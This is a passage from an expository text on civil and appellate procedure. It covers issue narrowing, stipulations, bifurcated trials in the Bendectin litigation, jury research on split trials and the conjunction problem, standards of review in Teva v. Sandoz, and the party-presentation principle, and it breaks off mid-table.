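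Ginsburg had the better argument about the court order the society wanted. If Hastings now required every group to admit everyone, and could lawfully do so, a ruling that it had acted wrongly in 2004 would not get the society registered. But the stipulation did not explain why Hastings had adopted the policy. Alito thought the evidence strongly suggested that Hastings had produced the policy during the lawsuit to justify a rejection it had made for other reasons. Justice Kennedy, who voted with the majority, wrote that the stipulation left no basis for alleging a hidden discriminatory purpose. Kennedy read too much into the stipulation, because a school can adopt a rule for everyone in order to keep one group out.

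The Supreme Court sent the pretext claim back to the court of appeals, which was to consider it only if the society had properly raised it there. The Ninth Circuit's *Christ. Legal Soc., et al v. Kane, et al* (2010) rejected the claim because the society's opening brief had not made it. The judges added that the claim contradicted the stipulation, and that the society might be able to sue again if Hastings discriminated in future. The stipulation gave the courts a clear question they could answer, but the case ended without a ruling on whether Hastings had invented its policy to keep the society out.

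### Whether narrowing saved time or improved decisions

Many judges and lawyers believed that pretrial conferences shortened trials and led to more settlements. *The Pretrial Conference and Effective Justice* (Rosenberg, 1964) tested this belief on personal injury cases in New Jersey from 1960 to 1962. Rabin (1965) describes the design in *Rosenberg*, a review of the book. New Jersey normally required a conference in every such case. The courts kept this requirement for about 1,500 cases, and in another 1,500 they held a conference only if a party asked for one, which happened in about half. The conferences were designed to narrow the issues and encourage stipulations, not directly to produce settlements, so the study came close to testing the effect of narrowing itself.

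Cases with a compulsory conference settled no more often than the others, and their trials were no shorter. Judges spent more time in total on these cases because they also had to hold the conferences. The researchers also asked the judges and lawyers in each case how well the trial had gone. The table gives the percentage of trials that met each standard.

| Standard | Conference compulsory | Conference optional, all cases | Optional, none held | Optional, held on request |
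|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides well prepared | 85 | 84 | 85 | 81 |
| Theories clearly brought out | 94 | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| Issues emerged clearly | 91 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| No evidence on extraneous or undisputed issues | 82 | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| No repetitive evidence | 82 | 79 | 80 | 79 |
| No essential evidence left out | 83 | 73 | 77 | 66 |

The compulsory group did slightly better on every standard, and Rosenberg inferred that conferences improve trials. Rabin doubted this because the people who rated the trials knew which cases had included a conference, so their opinion of conferences could have affected their ratings. He also noticed that when conferences were optional, cases without one did better on four of the six standards. The parties had chosen whether to have a conference, so these two groups may have differed from the start. Rosenberg had considered and rejected the idea that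 the cases without one were easier to try well.

Narrowing should affect the fourth standard most directly. Trials avoided extraneous and undisputed matters in 82 percent of cases with a compulsory conference and 81 percent with a requested one, against 73 percent with none. If these ratings are right, the conferences removed some needless evidence without making trials measurably shorter. Rabin suggested that the issues in injury cases may rarely allow much narrowing, and that conferences might help more in less routine disputes. He also noted that the study omitted the lawyers' time. A conference took a judge about twenty minutes on average, but defence lawyers usually charged insurers $75 for one. After the study, New Jersey stopped requiring conferences in car accident cases.

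In 1990, Congress passed the Civil Justice Reform Act to reduce cost and delay in the federal courts. The Act required ten districts to adopt a set of principles that included early involvement by the judge and limits on discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?*, a RAND study by Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (1996), compared these districts with ten similar ones, using a sample of more than 12,000 cases. The programme had little effect on how long cases took, what they cost or whether people thought them fair. However, this is weak evidence about whether the principles themselves work, because most judges said they had not changed how they managed cases.

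The researchers learned more by comparing individual cases, since judges varied widely in how they worked. Cases ended about a month and a half sooner when a judge began managing them within six months of filing. Setting a trial date early saved another one and a half to two months. But the median cost to each litigant was $12,000 with early management and $9,000 without it, and lawyers worked a median of 95 hours rather than 60. Lawyers seemed to do much the same work in less time, and the judge's involvement gave them extra meetings and documents to prepare. Cutting the limit on discovery from six months to four also shortened cases, and it reduced lawyers' work by about 17 hours. The researchers estimated that early management, an early trial date and shorter discovery could together cut the length of longer cases by about 30 percent without raising costs.

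These figures come from comparing judges who already worked in different ways, and Kakalik and colleagues warn that the effects would probably be smaller if every judge adopted the same methods. They did not measure the effect of narrowing the issues separately from the rest of case management, and the time savings they could identify came mainly from deadlines and early supervision. Together with the New Jersey results, this gives little reason to think that narrowing makes ordinary lawsuits faster or cheaper. Neither study checked whether the courts reached the right result more often, so the New Jersey ratings are the only evidence for better decisions.

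### Why parties refuse to concede

A party that expects to lose on a point can still have good reasons to contest it. The bakery must prove that the thermostat was faulty. If the oven company concedes this, the bakery no longer needs to pay an engineer to testify. If the company denies it, the engineer might change his mind or do badly under questioning, and the extra expense might persuade the bakery to accept a smaller settlement. Early in the case, the company may also not know whether the thermostat was faulty, and a denial gives it time to find out before deciding whether to concede.

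The federal rules are meant to make unreasonable denials expensive. If the company refuses to admit the fault under Rule 36 and the bakery later proves it, the judge can order the company to pay the bakery's costs of proving it, including lawyers' fees. But the company can avoid this by showing it had reasonable grounds to think it might win on the point. The threat is also often weak because most cases settle before anyone has proved anything at trial.

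Lawyers also have reason to be cautious because a party that concedes a fact early may not yet know which of its arguments will depend on it. The Christian Legal Society, for example, agreed to a description of a policy, and the courts later used that description to rule out arguments the society still wanted to make.

A party sometimes refuses a concession that would help prove its case. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the government charged a man with possessing a gun after an earlier conviction for a serious crime. He offered to concede the conviction so that the jury would not hear that the crime was an assault, but the prosecutors refused. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have made them accept. It also said that prosecutors may normally refuse such offers and prove their case with evidence they choose, because a bare admission can be less persuasive than the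 full story.

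## Trying one question first in the Bendectin litigation

Even when neither side will concede anything, a judge can narrow a trial by having the jury answer one disputed question first and going on to the rest only if the answer leaves something to decide. Unlike a pretrial order, which removes points from dispute, this method changes only what the jury hears first. A federal court in Ohio used it on a large scale in 1985, in lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy.

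### The power to split a trial

*Rule 42. Consolidation; Separate Trials* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to try any issue separately "for convenience, to avoid prejudice, or to expedite and economize", but the judge must preserve any right to a jury. The usual split is between liability (whether the defendant has to pay at all) and damages (how much). Gensler (2000), in *Bifurcation Unbound*, argues for more splitting and estimates how much trial time it could save. Suppose defendants win half of all trials on liability, and another fifth of trials settle after the defendant loses on liability. Then 70 percent of trials stop before the damages stage. If damages evidence takes a third of an average trial, the courts save about 23 percent of their trial time.

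Federal judges have had this power since 1938 but rarely use it in ordinary cases. Gensler traces their caution largely to a 1966 committee note that warned against routinely separating issues. Also, few questions can end a whole case. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to hold a first trial on whether a man suing for wrongful termination had been an employee or an independent contractor, because his defamation claim would have required a second trial either way.

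Splitting a trial also requires a first answer precise enough for the next stage to use. In *Gasoline Products Co. v. Champlin Refining Co.* (1931), an appeals court had ordered a new trial on damages alone in a contract dispute. The first jury had returned a general verdict, naming the winner without giving findings. A second jury could not have told from it when the contract began, what its terms were or when the company broke it. The Supreme Court held that a court may retry an issue alone only if the issue is distinct enough from the others that a separate retrial would not cause injustice.

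Rule 49 lets the judge avoid this problem by asking for a special verdict, in which the jury answers each question of fact in writing and the judge applies the law to the answers. The questions need careful drafting, as Gensler shows with the long litigation over the Attica prison riot. An appeals court threw out the plaintiffs' verdicts because the form given to the first jury did not identify which acts were unlawful, so the second jury had set damages for unspecified acts.

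### Twenty-two days on causation

*In re Bendectin Litigation* (1988) was an appeal to the Sixth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Ohio and three nearby states. It involved 1,180 claims in about 844 cases. Families of children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken while pregnant. Most of the complaints were nearly identical and accused the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, of negligence, breach of warranty, fraud and other wrongs.

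The trial judge, Rubin, asked the lawyers to agree on which common issues the jury should hear first. The company proposed a single issue, whether the drug was so dangerous that the company had a duty to warn about it. The plaintiffs wanted all the connected issues tried at once. Rubin then listed three himself: whether Bendectin caused birth defects, whether it was unreasonably dangerous, and whether the company had given doctors adequate warnings. In April 1984, two months before the scheduled trial date, he limited the first stage to causation. The case would end if the company won that stage. If the plaintiffs won, the same jury would go on to the other liability questions, and damages would come last.

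Merrell Dow then offered $120 million to settle all present and future Bendectin cases, as Rubin recounts in *In re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (1985). The offer depended on Rubin treating the plaintiffs as a single class. The Sixth Circuit held that he could not, and the trial began in February 1985.

The trial lasted 22 days. The jury had to decide whether the plaintiffs had shown it was more likely than not that Bendectin "is a proximate cause of human birth defects" when women took it at normal doses while the fetus's organs were forming. Judge Rubin told the jurors that a proximate cause naturally leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened, and that an injury can have more than one proximate cause. The jurors answered no. If they had answered yes, they would have had to decide which of eight kinds of harm the drug caused.

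Rubin entered judgment for the company, and the Sixth Circuit upheld nearly all of it. The court ordered Rubin to dismiss thirteen suits by Ohio residents because he had no jurisdiction over them, so those families could sue again. It also left in place his order returning some other Ohio residents' cases to the state courts, but the loss was final for everyone else in the trial.

A "no" on causation ended every claim, because none of the plaintiffs' legal theories allowed a child to recover for a defect the drug could not have caused. After a "yes," the jury would still have had to decide whether the company was at fault, and each family would have had to show that the drug, rather than something else, had harmed their own child. A "no" also didn't require jurors to be sure that Bendectin was harmless, since a juror who thought it 40 percent likely that the drug caused birth defects had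 to give the same answer as one who was certain it didn't.

Rubin's main reason for the split was time. Courts had tried four Bendectin cases individually, and those trials took an average of 38 days. He calculated that 1,100 such trials would occupy 182 judges for a year. Saving this time meant that 1,180 claims depended on one jury. Separate juries would probably have disagreed with one another, so an unlucky choice of jurors would have defeated one family's claim instead of hundreds. But the Ohio families might have gained little from separate trials. According to the publisher's description of *Bendectin on Trial*, Sanders's study of the whole litigation, nobody collected any damages in twenty years of lawsuits.

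### Whether causation could stand alone

The plaintiffs' lawyers told the Sixth Circuit that the jury could not judge causation properly without hearing about the company's conduct. Their argument was partly legal. They wanted a drug company that had broken the labelling laws to have to disprove causation, as courts sometimes require of wrongdoers. In a California case, a father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required in place of one. Nobody knew how the two had died, so the court required the motel to show that its breach had not caused the deaths.

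The Sixth Circuit replied that a court can shift the burden like this only if the breach and the harm are substantially likely to be connected. Ordinary experience doesn't connect a badly labelled drug with a birth defect the way it connects a missing lifeguard with a drowning. The judges also held that a failure to warn makes no difference if the drug is harmless. They borrowed a textbook example in which a train approaches a crossing without signalling and a driver runs into its sixty-eighth car, a crash the missing signal did not cause.

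This answers the legal argument, but the company's conduct could also have been evidence about the drug. The plaintiffs wanted to show that the Bunde-Bowles study had been prepared fraudulently. Merrell Dow relied on this study, which had found fewer birth defects among the children of women who took Bendectin. Rubin excluded the evidence of fraud but let the plaintiffs attack the study's accuracy. One of their experts testified that some patients appeared in both the treated and untreated groups, and that others might never have taken the drug. He said that the study showed a 50 percent higher risk in the untreated group, but that without the suspect data the Bendectin group would have had a 30 percent higher risk.

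The Sixth Circuit thought such technical criticism was a better guide than evidence of motive, which can prejudice a jury and does little to show how flawed a study is. That is fair when the flaws are visible in the data, but when they aren't, jurors have good reason to distrust figures from someone who cheated. Splitting the trial therefore probably did deprive the plaintiffs of some relevant evidence. The loss was limited because the same expert told the jury that the study was "totally worthless".

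Judge Jones accepted the split "reluctantly and with serious reservation". The Sixth Circuit had earlier approved a separate trial on causation after a fire in Kentucky, but all the victims of that fire had suffered in one event. The Bendectin mothers had taken the drug at different times and in different circumstances, and he doubted that one answer could fit more than eight hundred cases. A drug might harm only a small group of unusually susceptible people. The majority answered that Rubin had allowed evidence about individuals, and that no witness had testified that some people were especially susceptible to Bendectin. Jones still agreed that the plaintiffs had lost because they failed to prove any link to the drug.

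The plaintiffs also complained that the trial had been artificially sterile. Rubin had kept every child under ten, and any older plaintiff with visible defects, out of the courtroom. They could watch on video from another room, and they used separate elevators so that no juror would meet them. He also barred the lawyers from naming thalidomide, which Merrell Dow had once tested and which was notorious for causing birth defects. In the Kentucky fire case, the Sixth Circuit had itself warned that a trial on causation alone could have a "sterile or laboratory atmosphere".

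This time the court replied that Rubin had told the jurors to remember that real people were involved, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been free to show photographs. It also thought that hearing more issues might have overburdened the jury. Jones dissented on the exclusion of the children because Rubin had shut them out without seeing any of them or holding a hearing. The Sixth Circuit had required such a hearing in another case a few months after the trial, but the majority declined to apply that rule retroactively. Jones's argument was stronger, because Rubin could have tried causation alone and still seen the plaintiffs before deciding whether their presence would sway the jury.

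### What splitting does to verdicts

Critics say that split trials favour defendants. Rubin answered that plaintiffs should not be able to use a strong case on negligence to make up for a weak one on causation, and the Sixth Circuit approved that answer. Gensler reviews the main studies of whether juries let one make up for the other.

In 1990 the psychologists Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens published an experiment with 66 six-person mock juries. The jurors listened to a four-hour audiotape, with slides, of an invented trial. The plaintiffs claimed that a chemical company's pollution had given them ailments ranging from skin rashes to high blood pressure, as well as a fear of cancer. Some juries heard all the evidence before deciding anything, and others heard and decided one issue at a time. The researchers also varied how many questions each jury had to answer, so some juries heard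 the entire case but decided only causation.

Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan had studied real trials in 1963 in the federal court in Chicago, which had adopted a local rule encouraging judges to try liability before damages in injury cases. Judge Miner, who had proposed the rule, applied it on the court's own motion in *O'Donnell v. Watson Bros. Transportation Company* (1960), a $150,000 claim over a car crash. He had predicted that splitting trials would save 28 to 32 percent of trial time, but Zeisel and Callahan found a saving of about 20 percent.

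A third study, by Stephan Landsman and colleagues, used a videotaped trial modelled on an asbestos case and separated punitive damages, which punish the defendant, from the rest of the case. The table gives the percentage of cases that plaintiffs won in each study, as reported in Gensler's review.

| Study and outcome | Issues heard together | Issues heard separately |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Bordens: jury found causation, its only question | 87.5 | 25 |
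| Horowitz and Bordens: jury found causation, all juries | 85.4 | 68.6 |
| Zeisel and Callahan: plaintiff won or settled during trial | 66 | 44 |
| Landsman and colleagues: company found liable | 55.2 | 42.8 |

The first row comes closest to the Bendectin trial, but it probably rests on very few juries, since the percentages match seven out of eight and two out of eight. The true gap could be much smaller. The Chicago figures come from real cases, but the judges chose which cases to split and may have picked those where the plaintiff looked likely to lose. In Landsman's study, splitting the trial affected people who decided alone. When people deliberated as juries, the main difference was that more juries failed to agree when they heard all the issues in one trial.

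All three studies still point the same way, and the recordings of Horowitz and Bordens's juries suggest a reason. Juries that heard the entire case used evidence of the plaintiffs' injuries to support their findings, particularly on causation. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes similar research in which mock jurors considered the severity of an injury when deciding whether the defendant was liable. A jury can usually learn little about who caused an injury from how severe it is. Part of the plaintiffs' advantage in an ordinary trial therefore seems to come from evidence that should not count towards causation. However, none of these studies used a case with a known right answer, so they cannot show that split trials produce more accurate verdicts.

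Splitting also led to larger awards when defendants lost. Horowitz and Bordens's juries awarded an average of $429,000 after separate hearings and $274,000 after a single one. One explanation is that in a single trial, jurors who are unsure about liability can compromise by finding for the plaintiff but awarding less. In Landsman's study, the company's average loss across all juries, including those that awarded nothing, was about $1.7 million with a split and $450,000 without one. But *Compensating plaintiffs and punishing defendants*, another mock-jury study, found that jurors did not misuse evidence about punishment when they set compensation, so a split had little to correct. Defendants in injury cases probably win more often when the issues are tried separately, but they do not necessarily pay less overall.

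Some scholars thought the compromises were worth keeping. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. Juries often softened this by finding for the plaintiff and reducing the award. Jack Weinstein, then a law professor, objected in 1961 that a separate trial on liability would stop them from doing this. Lewis Mayers had argued in 1938 that applying a harsh rule strictly would create pressure to change it, but plaintiffs would have lost cases in the meantime.

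### Two elements at 70 percent

Separate questions can also help a plaintiff whose case is weak as a whole. To win on negligence, a family had to prove both that the company was careless and that its carelessness had harmed their child. Suppose a jury thinks each is 70 percent likely, and learning that one is true would not change the odds of the other. The chance that both are true is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. Each element passes the civil standard of more likely than not, so the plaintiff wins, although the claim as a whole is more likely false than true. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made it well known in the 1970s.

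A trial in stages makes the problem harder to see. Once a jury has found causation, jurors treat it as settled in the next stage, and the remaining 30 percent of doubt no longer counts. In a single trial, jurors who feel uneasy about both elements might combine their doubts.

One reply is that the elements of a real claim are rarely independent. If a company hid its test results because they showed harm, evidence of the concealment makes both carelessness and causation more likely. When two elements are each 70 percent likely, the chance that both are true can be as high as 70 percent, or as low as 40 percent if the facts that support one tend to undermine the other. This reply makes the problem smaller in many cases but doesn't solve it.

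A court could instead apply the standard to the claim as a whole. Two independent, equally likely elements would then each have to be about 71 percent likely, and five would each have to be about 87 percent likely. The strength of proof required on each element would depend on how many elements the law happened to divide the claim into. Jurors would also have to keep track of their remaining doubts, because yes-or-no answers do not record them.

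Other scholars, including Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, deny that jurors should multiply probabilities. In their view, the jury compares whole accounts of what happened and chooses the more plausible one. Psychological research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, which Gensler describes, gives this some support. They found that jurors build a story from the evidence, fill its gaps from their own experience, and pick the verdict that fits it best. In one of their studies, only 55 percent of the events, motives and goals in jurors' stories had appeared in the testimony.

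In the example, the plaintiff's full account has a probability of 49 percent. There is a 21 percent chance that the company was careless but did no harm, a 21 percent chance that it did harm without being careless, and a 9 percent chance that it did neither. The plaintiff's account is more than twice as likely as any single rival, so on this view the plaintiff should win. But the company is not liable under any of the three rivals, and together they come to 51 percent. The gap between the plaintiff's account and the combined rivals grows with the number of elements. With ten independent elements at 70 percent each, the plaintiff's account is still the most likely, at about 2.8 percent against 1.2 percent for the nearest rival, but it is almost certainly false. Comparing accounts is a good description of how jurors think, but it justifies their verdicts only when the parts of a story support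 one another, as they often do.

If jurors do think in stories, a trial on one issue gives them only part of the story. Gensler expects such a trial to help jurors, because they have less evidence to remember and hear it grouped by issue. His argument is plausible for a long scientific dispute like the one over Bendectin, though the mock-jury research tested how splitting the trial changed verdicts, not how well jurors understood the evidence.

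The conjunction problem did not affect the Bendectin verdict, because the jury rejected the first element. If causation is less than 50 percent likely, so is any claim that requires it, however strong the evidence of negligence. For the same reason, one mistaken "no" defeats an otherwise sound claim, a weakness that AI debate researchers study under the name of sensitivity.

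## Appeals decided on a fixed record

The families who lost the Bendectin trial could ask the Sixth Circuit to correct Judge Rubin's rulings, but they could not submit a new study of the drug or call another expert. A court of appeals looks for mistakes in what the trial court did and does not retry the case. Several rules limit which mistakes it will consider and how closely it will look for them.

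### What a court of appeals will consider

Suppose a judge tries the bakery's case against the oven company without a jury and awards the bakery $80,000. The company appeals to a panel of three judges. The panel works only from the trial record and will not take new evidence, so if the company learns after the trial that grease had been building up in the oven for months, it must ask the trial judge to reopen the case.

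In most cases, the company must also have objected at the trial. If its lawyer didn't object when a witness repeated what a firefighter had told her, he normally cannot complain about that testimony on appeal. The trial judge could have dealt with the objection in a minute. Without this rule, a lawyer could also keep quiet about a mistake and raise it only if his client lost.

Then the company has to choose its complaints. A court of appeals generally ignores any that the opening brief leaves out, which is how the Christian Legal Society lost its claim that Hastings had invented its policy. The U.S. Supreme Court is stricter. It chooses most of its cases and normally answers only the question it agreed to hear. In an order in U.S. Reports (1949), the official collection of its decisions, the Court agreed to decide only whether government employees could properly serve on the jury that had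 convicted Eugene Dennis, a Communist Party leader, of contempt of Congress.

For each complaint that gets this far, the panel applies a standard of review, which sets how wrong the trial judge must have been before the panel will step in.

| Ruling the company attacks | Standard of review | The panel reverses if |
|---|---|---|
| A product-safety statute covers ovens | Afresh (lawyers say "de novo") | It reads the statute differently |
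| The thermostat caused the fire | Clear error | It is firmly convinced that the finding is wrong |
| The company's second engineer may not testify | Abuse of discretion | No reasonable judge would have made that choice |

The panel defers even more to a jury's findings, asking only whether a reasonable jury could have reached them on the evidence. Whatever the standard, the panel will usually uphold a judgment if the mistake made no difference to the result.

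The standards differ because the two courts have different information. Both courts can read the statute, and the appeals panel has three judges to read it. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) argues that a court with more judges should decide better if each judge is reasonably competent. If each judge reads the statute correctly 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 78 percent of the time.

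The panel is worse placed than the trial judge to decide what caused the fire, because she watched both sides' engineers answer questions and the panel has only a transcript. Suppose she gets findings like this right 80 percent of the time and the panel would get them right 70 percent of the time, again with independent errors. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and she will be right in 24 of those, so a panel that always followed its own view would make the results worse.

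But sometimes a transcript is so one-sided that the panel can be 95 percent sure of its answer. If the trial judge disagreed, she was probably wrong. On these figures, the panel should overrule her whenever it has good reason to be more than 80 percent sure. The clear-error standard has much the same effect without the numbers.

### Sending up one question of law

A party usually has to wait for the trial court's final judgment before it can appeal, so an early legal error can waste a whole trial. Suppose a state bars any suit over an appliance filed more than three years after its installation, and the bakery sued after four. The trial judge rules that the time limit does not apply to fires. If she is wrong, the suit should have been dismissed without a trial over what the thermostat did.

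Section 1292(b) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets her find out early. She can certify in writing that her order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial room for disagreement about that question, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. The company then has ten days to apply to the court of appeals, which can refuse. Judge Carnes of the Eleventh Circuit describes the procedure as an exception to the final-judgment rule. The case continues in the trial court meanwhile unless a judge pauses it.

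This is the closest American procedure comes to sending a single crux to a higher court. In the bakery's case, though, the appeal ends the dispute only if the panel applies the time limit, in which case the bakery loses everything. If the panel agrees with the trial judge, the parties still have a trial ahead of them.

Judges have kept the device for questions that require little reading. In *Ahrenholz v. Board of Trustees* (2000), Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit took "question of law" to mean an abstract point that a court of appeals could settle without studying the record. The meaning of the time limit would qualify, but whether the bakery had enough evidence about the thermostat would not. The Supreme Court held in *Yamaha Motor Corp. v. Calhoun* (1996) that the panel reviews the trial judge's order, not just her question, and may decide any issue fairly included in the order.

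A question can also reach an appeals court too late to save much work. In *Tidewater Oil Co. v. United States*, an antitrust case that went to the U.S. Supreme Court, the company asked to be dismissed from the suit in April 1971, after about five years of pretrial work. The trial judge refused but certified the question for immediate appeal. The Ninth Circuit then rejected the appeal because a special statute for government antitrust suits gave it no power to hear one.

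### Teva v. Sandoz and the meaning of "molecular weight"

Many questions mix law and fact, and a panel then has to decide which parts to review afresh. *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015) concerned Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Teva's patent on a method of making the drug described its active ingredient, copolymer-1, as having "a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons" (a kilodalton is a unit of molecular mass). Teva sued when Sandoz tried to sell a generic version.

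Sandoz replied that the patent was invalid because it did not define the invention clearly. Copolymer-1 is a mixture of molecules of different sizes, and chemists can calculate the molecular weight of a mixture in at least three ways. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the patent did not specify which one to use. The Court illustrated how the methods differ with a sample of ten molecules, four weighing 6 kilodaltons, three weighing 8 and three weighing 9.

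| Method | Calculation | Result (kilodaltons) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak average | The weight of the commonest molecule | 6 |
| Number average | Total weight divided by the number of molecules: 75 ÷ 10 | 7.5 |
| Weight average | Each molecule counts in proportion to its weight: 579 ÷ 75 | 7.72 |

All three results fall between 5 and 9, but another mixture could fall inside that range by one method and outside it by another. A competitor might not know whether such a product infringed the patent.

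Teva said "molecular weight" in the patent meant the peak average, which is the weight of the most common molecule. Sandoz pointed to a graph in the patent that seemed to contradict this. The legend gave one sample's molecular weight as 7.7, but the curve for that sample peaked at about 6.8. The two figures should have matched under Teva's reading.

Teva's expert testified that the peak shifts slightly when a chemist converts the raw laboratory data into a curve like this one, and that a skilled person would know this. Sandoz's expert testified that no such shift would occur. The trial judge believed Teva's expert and concluded that the graph did not count against Teva's reading, that the term meant peak average, and that the patent was valid.

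The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, reviewed the entire case afresh. It noticed the mismatch in the graph, did not accept the explanation from Teva's expert, and held the patent invalid. The Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that the Federal Circuit had reviewed part of the case by the wrong standard. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, separated the questions as follows.

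| Question | Kind | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Would a skilled chemist expect the peak to shift? | Fact, on which experts disagreed | Clear error |
| What does a technical term generally mean to people in the field? | Fact, if experts disagree | Clear error |
| Does the graph undermine Teva's reading? | Law, drawn from the finding about the shift | Afresh |
| What does the term mean in this patent? | Law | Afresh |

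If the trial judge had read only the patent and the inventors' correspondence with the patent office, her whole interpretation would have been a ruling of law, and the Federal Circuit would have owed her no deference. It owed her deference on the shift because she had gone outside those documents and chosen between two witnesses. Breyer added that a finding of fact remains one even when it almost decides what a patent means. An appeals panel therefore cannot treat a question as legal just because the case depends on it.

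The Federal Circuit's judges see far more patents than an ordinary trial judge does, but as Breyer pointed out, the trial judge had sat through the entire proceeding and so had a better chance to become familiar with the science. Breyer's own opinion contains a mistake that a chemist on the witness stand could have quickly corrected. It puts the weight average of the ten molecules at "more than 8", but IPBiz (2015), a patent-law blog, worked out that the standard formula gives 7.72.

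Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented. SCOTUSblog explains that the two sides disagreed about whether a patent is more like a contract or a statute. A judge interpreting a contract may have to find out what two real people intended, which is a fact about the past. Thomas thought that a patent binds the public as a statute does, so its meaning should not depend on which experts happened to testify in one lawsuit. He also called the skilled reader of patents a legal fiction, since no such person ever formed an understanding for a court to discover. Breyer answered that few patent disputes depend on such factual findings, and that later courts would often follow the earlier ruling.

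Thomas's worry about the public is serious, but it applies less well to the shift in the curve. Whether a peak moves when someone converts the data is a fact about chemistry, and an appeals panel that reads two chemists' testimony learns no more about it than the trial judge who heard them. He was more persuasive about incentives. A party that wins at trial now has a reason to present as many of the rulings in its favor as possible as findings of fact, and the two sides can spend an appeal arguing over which rulings count as fact.

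When the case came back in 2015, the Federal Circuit deferred to the finding about the shift but again held the claim invalid, by two votes to one. It did so because the applicants had given the patent office different definitions of molecular weight in applications for two related patents. The dispute over the graph had looked like the crux, but Teva lost even with that point settled in its favour.

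### Whether judges may leave the parties' questions

All these rules assume that the parties have picked the right questions. Sometimes they have not, and judges disagree about what to do then.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the strictest recent answer in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in California. She charged each client $6,800 to apply under a programme whose deadline she knew they had missed, and she took in more than $3.3 million. A jury convicted her under a statute that makes it a crime to encourage or induce a foreigner to come to or live in the United States illegally. She argued that the statute did not cover her conduct, that it was too vague, and that the First Amendment protected her right to file applications for her clients.

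The Ninth Circuit heard these arguments and then invited three outside organisations to address issues the court had chosen itself. One, which Sineneng-Smith had never raised, was whether the statute was overbroad, meaning that it threatened so much lawful speech by other people that the government should not be able to enforce it against anyone. At the new hearing, the organisations had 20 minutes to argue and her lawyer had 10. The court then struck the provision down, partly because it might cover a grandmother who begged her grandchild to stay in the country.

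The Supreme Court unanimously set this decision aside as an abuse of discretion. Justice Ginsburg wrote that American courts follow the principle of party presentation, under which the parties frame the issues and the judge acts as a neutral arbiter. A defendant with a competent lawyer presumably knows which arguments serve her best. The principle also protects the judge's neutrality, since a judge who has designed one side's argument will find it harder to weigh the other side's reply.

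Ginsburg called the principle "supple, not ironclad". Courts may correct a badly labelled motion filed by someone without a lawyer, and in an earlier case the Supreme Court had let a judge correct the government's obvious miscalculation of a filing deadline. She also listed recent cases in which the Court had asked for extra briefs, usually to clarify a point or to check that it could hear the case. She thought none of these cases resembled what the Ninth Circuit had done.

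The first argument for giving appeal courts more freedom is that everyone at trial may miss a mistake. In federal criminal cases, a court of appeals may correct a "plain" error that no one objected to at trial. The error must be obvious, must have affected the defendant's important rights, and must seriously damage the fairness or reputation of the courts. In *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), a probation officer had counted one old conviction twice, which raised the recommended sentence from 70–87 months to 77–96. The defence missed the mistake, and the judge imposed 78 months. The Supreme Court held that the court of appeals should have sent the case back for a new sentence, which a strict rule against late objections would have prevented.

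Judges also have to get the law right, because their rulings guide people who took no part in the case. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993), the parties argued about the meaning of a 1916 banking law that both treated as still in force. The court of appeals raised that question itself and concluded that Congress had repealed the law in 1918. The Supreme Court held that the court of appeals was entitled to raise the question, since a court should not have to interpret a law that no longer exists. But it decided that the court of appeals had misread the 1918 statute, which contained misplaced quotation marks, and that Congress had not repealed the 1916 law.

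The two principles conflicted in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008). A trial judge had given a defendant 10 years for an offence that required at least 25. The defendant appealed for a shorter sentence, and the government did not appeal. The court of appeals added 15 years on its own initiative, relying on the plain-error rule. Although the trial judge had made a clear mistake of law, the Supreme Court reversed the increase because the government had chosen not to ask for a longer sentence.

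Pohlman (2022) objects that the Supreme Court in *Sineneng-Smith* used party presentation as a new kind of ground for setting aside a decision but explained very little about its power to enforce that principle. The commentary on Oyez's page for *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* adds that the Court, much like the Ninth Circuit, decided the case on a point unrelated to the parties' arguments.

That criticism is fair, but later events support the Court's caution. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a defendant who had promised people citizenship through adult adoption raised the overbreadth argument himself. After both sides had argued the point, the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly, as covering only people who intentionally solicit or assist specific illegal acts, and upheld it by seven votes to two. The question needed an answer, but Sineneng-Smith's appeal was a poor case for deciding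 it. A judge who suspects that both sides have the law wrong can usually ask them to write about it before ruling. The Ninth Circuit instead made its new question the main one and invited the parties only to comment on what outsiders said.

### When a majority rejects every ground

Even well-chosen questions can leave a panel with a problem, because its members have to combine their votes on the outcome as well as their answers to the questions. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), in which an insurer from the District of Columbia had sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland.

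The case did not involve federal law, so the court could hear it only because the two companies came from different places. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. According to Quimbee's *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co*, the Supreme Court had ruled in 1805 that a resident of the District was not a citizen of a state. In 1940 Congress passed an act that opened the federal courts to the District's citizens anyway. The trial court held the act unconstitutional, and the court of appeals agreed.

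The Court could uphold the act by overruling the 1805 decision and treating the District as a state for this purpose, or by holding that Congress, which governs the District, may give federal courts cases that Article III does not mention. The nine justices split into three groups.

| Justices | The District counts as a state | Congress may go beyond Article III | The act is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
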